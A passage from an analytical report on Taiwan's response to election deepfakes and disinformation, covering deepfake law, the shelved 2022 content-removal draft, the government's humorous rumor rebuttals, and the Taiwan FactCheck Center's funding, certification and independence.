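Lin considers the law too narrow but sees its limits as an attempt to stay within constitutional bounds. Lin compares it with a broader California law, which let even a voter who received a deceptive deepfake sue the person who distributed it. A federal judge blocked the California law within weeks of its enactment in 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. American rulings don't bind Taiwan's courts, but Taiwan's free speech doctrine comes largely from American law.

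A broader law could threaten satire such as Wei's film. If Article 51-3 had covered a sitting president all year, Lai could have asked the police to examine a film that mocked his government. The police did find signs of AI in the film, and if they had also judged the voice convincing, the platforms would have had to take the film down. Lin is right that the present law leaves many victims without a remedy, but extending it would make his other complaint, about police judging satire, much more serious. A wider law would need a judge to make these decisions, or at least a fast appeal.

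### The draft act of 2022 and compulsory removal

In 2022 the National Communications Commission, Taiwan's media regulator, proposed general rules for online content in the Digital Intermediary Services Act, modeled on the European Union's Digital Services Act. The draft would have set different duties for different kinds of online service. It would also have let government agencies ask a court to order the removal of unlawful content and seek warnings on disputed posts in the meantime.

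The KMT and many members of the public saw the draft as a threat to online speech, and the role planned for the courts evidently wasn't enough to reassure them. According to Su, the DPP quickly shelved the draft despite its majority in the legislature, without opening a public discussion of how to govern the internet. Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation* also attributes the withdrawal to public concern about censorship.

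Taiwan's history helps explain the reaction. Under martial law, which lasted from 1949 to 1987, the government, the KMT and the military controlled the three television stations. Audrey Tang, the first minister of digital affairs, cites that period as a reason for opposing censorship. Wei's father also referred to that period in July 2026, although Wei once worked for the KMT, which was in power then.

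Legislators have nevertheless accepted narrower controls. In 2023 they made sexual deepfakes a specific crime and passed the election amendments. A 2024 fraud law introduced large fines for platforms that leave up fake videos of celebrities endorsing products. Tang told Melbourne Asia Review that deepfake advertisements had since disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in Taiwan. That claim was probably too optimistic, or the improvement didn't last, given the fake doctors that the center investigated in 2026. Still, these laws met much less resistance than the 2022 draft. Each deals with a particular kind of fake and an identifiable victim, who can usually say whether the recording is genuine.

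The removal mechanism that the Interior Ministry proposed in December 2026 would cover other election disinformation as well as deepfakes, so it would probably face the same objections that defeated the 2022 draft. Those objections would be even stronger if an agency, rather than a court, decided what to remove. The KMT can now point to the visit to Wei's home as an example of how officials might use such a power. The DPP lost its legislative majority in 2024, so it would need opposition votes to pass an amendment.

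Compulsory removal would also change how platforms behave. In 2021 Twitter complied with about 27 percent of the Taiwanese government's 95 removal requests, according to figures that Su cites. Platforms can protect lawful speech when they are free to refuse requests, but the threat of a heavy fine gives them a reason to delete posts before checking whether they are lawful. A rule confined to false instructions about voting, such as a wrong date or polling place, would be easier to defend because the CEC can check those against its own records. Claims about a candidate's past, which parties most want to make and to suppress, are harder to check.

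## How does the government answer rumors, and how separate is the center from it?

The government can also answer a false claim by publishing a correction instead of removing it. Officials call this clarification, and ministries, agencies and city governments do it for rumors about their own work. In the best-known version, "humor over rumor", officials put the facts in a joke so that people will want to share them.

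### From clarification pages to jokes

*Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024), a history of the state's response to foreign information manipulation, dates the government's practice of correcting rumors to 2017, when its main web portal added a section for this. The cabinet opened a similar page in May 2018. That September, the head of Taiwan's office in Osaka died by suicide after rumors about a crisis at Kansai Airport drew heavy criticism of the office. In December, a cabinet task force under the minister Lo Ping-cheng defined disinformation as false content spread maliciously that causes harm. It also set out four stages of response: detect, debunk, contain and discipline. Jokes are part of the debunking stage, and the policy included punishment from the start.

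Speed became a formal goal in July 2019, when Premier Su Tseng-chang proposed the "222" rule. It called for ministries to answer a rumor within an hour, with a title of up to 20 characters, a text of up to 200 characters and two images.

Many agencies pay private companies to monitor public opinion, which probably helps them find rumors early. When a ministry's team notices a rumor spreading online, it establishes the facts, writes a short message with a joke and a picture, and posts it on social media. Quartz reported in June 2020 that some agencies had hired professional comedians for this work. The message does not criticize the people who spread the rumor. Tang argues that calling a story vicious or harmful, which Taiwanese people call "slapping the face", only hardens the beliefs of those who accepted it.

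Tang has given two different deadlines for answering a rumor. At the TED conference in June 2020, Tang said two hours from spotting it. In an undated talk, Tang said one hour, which matches Su's 2019 rule. Both are targets, and nobody seems to have published how quickly ministries actually replied.

The standard example comes from February 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. People began panic buying toilet paper because of a rumor that Taiwan's factories were using up its raw material to make face masks. The government responded with a cartoon of Su wiggling his backside over the caption "we only have one pair of buttocks". In a 2021 speech (*Remarks at the EU DisinfoLab Annual Conference*, from Tang's office, PDIS), Tang explained that the Mandarin words for "stockpile" and "buttocks" sound the same. A table in the same picture showed that the pulp for toilet paper came from South America,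 while the materials for masks came from Taiwan. Tang said officials later traced the rumor to a toilet-paper retailer who wanted to increase sales.

### Did the jokes work?

In the 2021 speech, Tang said that humor could spread faster than outrage and that Taiwan had contained false stories about the pandemic without censorship or takedowns. For the toilet-paper rumor, the evidence that humor worked is that many people shared the cartoon and the panic passed. But panic buying also ends when shops restock or people have filled their cupboards. To separate these causes, someone would have needed to compare people who saw the cartoon with people who didn't, or at least track sales by the hour.

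The claim about censorship also needs qualifying, because police brought more charges against people for spreading rumors in 2019 and 2020, according to Yu, and human rights groups objected. The special pandemic law of February 2020 also covered rumors. Some people may have stopped sharing false stories because they feared a fine, so any drop in sharing can't be credited to the government's jokes alone. False stories about vaccines still spread widely while people abroad were praising the government's memes.

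Yi-Chieh Jessica Lin, a journalism professor at National Chengchi University, analyzed the government's pandemic messages and the false stories they answered. The study describes how officials used humor to build trust and appealed to people's sense of responsibility, and it credits fact-checking organizations with much of the trust between scientists and the public. An analysis of messages can't show how many readers changed their minds.

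The idea that ordinary corrections spread poorly has better support. A manager at MyGoPen told the Taipei Times (2022) that one person might pass a fake story to ten others but a fact-check to only two or three. These numbers were a rough guess, but they fit Tang's reason for using jokes.

The toilet-paper rumor was also easy to correct because it had little to do with party politics. Chang Yu-tzung, a political scientist at National Taiwan University, found that people of all backgrounds accept corrections about health and daily life. Committed DPP and KMT supporters, however, readily accept fact-checks that clear their own party but resist those that clear another, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. Chang studied fact-checks, but KMT voters would probably resist a joke from a DPP minister at least as much.

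### Can a joke answer a deepfake?

The cartoon worked as a correction because the government knew where the pulp came from. With a deepfake, officials often can't get the facts to refute it within an hour or two. They may need the original footage or a police examination, and the examination can be inconclusive, as it was for the video of Cheng Wen-tsan in 2023. If a ministry joked about a recording that later turned out to be real, its next correction would be less credible.

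Jokes also suit some targets of rumors better than others. Su could make fun of himself, but a ministry that wrote jokes to defend Puma Shen would be using public money to campaign for a DPP candidate. Many of the "noxparable" videos were mockery, with no factual claim to correct. A joke might still help against a fake that the government can quickly disprove, such as a false announcement in a minister's voice that an office will close.

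Ministries were still correcting AI fakes in 2025. Before the August referendum on restarting a nuclear plant, people shared claims that storm-damaged solar panels were poisoning water. One of the most popular videos was AI-generated and showed a bird dying after drinking. Chen and Ho write in *2025 in Review* that the Ministry of Environment publicly rebutted the claims. They don't mention the ministry using a joke, and it is unclear how often ministries still do.

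The government's attention had meanwhile moved toward fraud. Yu dates this shift to 2022, when the cabinet adopted its first anti-fraud guidelines. Scam victims lose money, so officials want to remove the advertisement before anyone sees it, and a witty reply helps little. Meta, which works with the digital and interior ministries and the police, removed more than 3.1 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between January and mid-July 2026 and disabled over 40,000 advertising accounts, according to *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告* (蘇, 2026). These figures don't measure how many advertisements got through. Officials responded to the fakes of Shen that autumn in the same way, with police reports and removal requests.

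Ministries also have less money for publicity since the opposition majority in the legislature cut agencies' media budgets by 60 percent in January 2025. The Taiwan FactCheck Center calculated that the health ministry, which had used pictures of a shiba inu to explain social distancing in dog lengths, was left with about NT$17.5 million of the NT$43.75 million it had requested. Even inexpensive memes require someone to watch for rumors and write the response.

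### Who pays the center?

The center's donations policy bars money from governments, political parties and politicians. The board must approve any gift of NT$1 million or more, and the center promises to publish all donations. *Support Us*, the center's English appeal from around the end of 2024, mentions refusing money from parties, politicians and advertisers but omits governments. The center's Chinese donation report includes governments, so the omission looks like loose drafting, though it is careless for an organization that people often accuse of working for the state.

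No government department or party appears in the published lists, which run to 2023. The lists include two early gifts of NT$100,000 from Chunghwa Telecom, a listed company whose largest shareholder is Taiwan's transport ministry. The sums are too small to matter much, but the policy has no rule for partly state-owned companies.

The center's largest donor was the Open Society network, founded by the American investor George Soros. It gave almost NT$14.5 million between 2021 and 2024, including about nine-tenths of all listed donations in 2022 and 2023. In early 2025 a rumor claimed that this money came from USAID, the US government's aid agency. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Lo Shih-hung, the center's chairman, denied it. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *「台灣事實查核中心」接受「開放社會基金會」(OSF)捐款說明* says the center asked its former contact at Open Society, who called the rumor fake news. This denial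 rests on the donor's word rather than an outside audit of its funding, but nobody has produced evidence for the USAID claim. A spokesperson for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office nevertheless used the donations to accuse American foundations of inciting "color revolutions", according to *True face of so-called US foundations in inciting ‘color revolutions’* (2025), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

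Donations were never enough to run the center. The 2023 total, about NT$2.7 million, would hardly cover the salaries of its 15 full-time employees that year. Most of its income comes from technology companies. Google's charitable arm pledged US$1 million in November 2021 for a three-year media literacy program, and Meta has paid the center to check posts since 2019. When the center rates a post false, Facebook labels it and shows it to fewer people, but Meta alone decides whether to delete the post or ban the account.

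By 2025 Meta provided nearly half of the center's revenue and Google more than 30 percent, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarized by the Taipei Times (2025). So the center was fairly independent of the Taiwanese state but depended heavily on two American companies whose platforms carry many of the rumors it checks. In late 2020, when critics called it a Facebook contractor, the center replied that it chose its own topics and published its methods. That may well be true of individual checks, but Meta could still put the center at risk by ending one contract.

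In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would drop its fact-checking partners in the United States. Meta's contract with the Taiwan FactCheck Center continued that year, but Eve Chiu, the center's chief executive, warned in December that it could expire in January 2026 and that losing the money would be critical. Meta hadn't answered the center's requests for continued funding, and it is unclear whether it renewed the contract. The center kept publishing checks through 2026, and in a joint exercise that February, it and other fact-checkers produced seven checks and explanations of rumors about hantavirus (Ho and Chen, *When Rumors Spread Before the Holidays*).

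The center has been looking for Taiwanese companies and small donors to replace Meta's funding. Local companies may also pose problems, since many need licenses or contracts from the government. Yu recommends that the state help build independent funding structures for fact-checkers without controlling or directly coordinating them. Such a fund could make the center less dependent on Meta, but the center would have to decide whether public money passed through an independent body still counts as government money.

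### Who checks the checkers?

Lo, a communications professor, chairs the foundation that has run the center since December 2020. The center says the board makes organizational decisions and stays out of daily editing. The center's checking rules require at least three members of the checking staff, including a manager, to approve a report before publication.

The main outside review comes from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), an American-based body that certifies fact-checkers. Its criteria forbid state control of what a group publishes, but a group with state funding can qualify if it explains how it protects its findings from its funders' influence. The Taipei Times overstated this rule in 2022 when it reported that certified groups may not take government money. The center's own ban on government donations is stricter than its certification requires.

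*Taiwan FactCheck Center* (Hung, 2023), an assessment for the network, found that the center met every requirement, including having no financial or institutional relationship with the state. To show that it treats all sides alike, the center submitted ten of its own checks, and Hung reviewed others independently. The center said it tracks how many checks it does on each party to avoid a serious imbalance, though it doesn't aim for exactly equal numbers. It gave no figures, which would have been the most useful evidence on this point. Hung, who teaches journalism at National Taiwan University, had been a guest on the center's podcast in June 2022. Taiwan's fact-checking world is small, and this connection doesn't discredit the assessment.

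The IFCN renewed the center's certification in August 2023, for the fifth year in a row, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *TFC’s IFCN signatory certification renewed for the the fifth consecutive year* (2023). It is unclear whether the IFCN has renewed it every year since.

The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *About Us* says the center has no commercial, financial or institutional relationship with the state. But Chou named two bodies as sources of its detection tools, and one of them, the National Institute of Cyber Security, belongs to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Using the institute's tools doesn't give the ministry a say in the center's verdicts, especially when checkers can find the original footage. The link would matter more if a government tool provided the only evidence against a recording that embarrassed the government.

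### Can the center contradict a ministry?

A ministry usually has the facts first, but it also has an interest in how they are presented. Yu therefore advises the government never to conflate official clarification with fact-checking. In a 2021 speech, Tang described the two as parts of one partnership, although she called the outside checkers neutral and independent. In November 2026 the police urged people to consult fact-checking platforms before sharing election rumors, 三立新聞網 reported. The advice is sensible, but the police also investigate people who share such rumors, so a suspicious reader may think the checkers are working with the police.

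The 2025 budget fight tested the center's independence, because the DPP cabinet was making claims about the cuts. On January 23 the cabinet held a press conference without a sign-language interpreter. A caption on the livestream blamed the opposition for cutting the cabinet's entire media budget, and the cabinet's spokesperson apologized to deaf viewers, as TVBS News reported. *【總預算案通過】還錢於民VS.癱瘓施政* (許, 陳 and colleagues, 2025), the center's review of the dispute, found that the legislature had cut the relevant budget from NT$51.95 million to NT$0.95 million and that the cabinet couldn't draw on other funds. The cut was about 98 percent of the budget rather than all of it, but the cabinet's explanation was largely correct. The review also concluded that all sides had picked out the facts that suited them.

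Several other checks went against claims that helped the DPP:

- Posts accused KMT legislators of deleting NT$10 million for vaccines. They had frozen it, so the health authorities could still ask the legislature to release it.
- A viral message claimed that a KMT-backed finance bill would "steal" money for pensions and other programs. The center rated it partly false, because the bill would move money from central to local government and couldn't touch the pensions.
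- A graphic gave the number of KMT members with Chinese identity cards as 360,000. The center found that someone had invented the party figures from unrelated data.

The center also corrected claims from the other side. Some politicians claimed that the legislature had cut nothing from the NT$9.5 billion disease-prevention budget, when it had cut at least NT$37.83 million. Another claim, made in a graphic, was that passport applications would continue as before, but several offices in central and southern Taiwan were due to close, according to Li in *Navigating Numbers*.

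These checks are good evidence that the center doesn't simply protect the government's side. They are weaker evidence that it will confront a ministry, because most of the pro-DPP claims it corrected came from social media posts and none of the checks found a ministry's main claim false.

Official records also limit what the center can do. The legislature didn't release the minutes of the budget session until February, so checkers had to work through a 20-hour video. Openfun, an open-data company, transcribed it with AI, and the news outlet Readr built a tool for searching the budget bills. Help like this lets checkers test a ministry's account without asking the ministry. But for many subjects, such as how many foreign students receive a government scholarship, the ministry's figures may be the only ones available.

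### Complaints from both camps

In mid-2020 the KMT said at a press conference that a group of pro-DPP media figures controlled the center. The center denied this the same day, citing its ban on political money, its certification and its policy of publishing corrections. Critics on the other side have claimed that allies of King Pu-tsung, a former KMT secretary-general, set up the center. A message on Cofacts, a volunteer fact-checking site, repeats that suspicion and defends the DPP's record on answering rumors. In late 2020 the center responded to the claim about King, saying that communications scholars and other public figures had founded it and that critics were reading too much into advisers' links to one university's journalism department. Other readers called the center pro-Beijing or objected to its checks of fraud claims in the 2020 American election.

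The center argued that such contradictory labels reflect its neutrality, but a biased organization can also annoy the side it favors, and some complaints are baseless. Its record of checks on both parties is better evidence, as is its willingness to disagree with official policy. Claire Chen, then its deputy editor, told the Taipei Times in 2022 that some regulation was necessary but that people who spread misinformation shouldn't be fined, because they may mean no harm or lack media literacy.

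In a survey the center ran that year, 60.6 percent of respondents expressed confidence in Taiwan's fact-checking groups, and 57.2 percent had never used one. At least 17.8 percent of respondents therefore had confidence in these groups without ever having used one.
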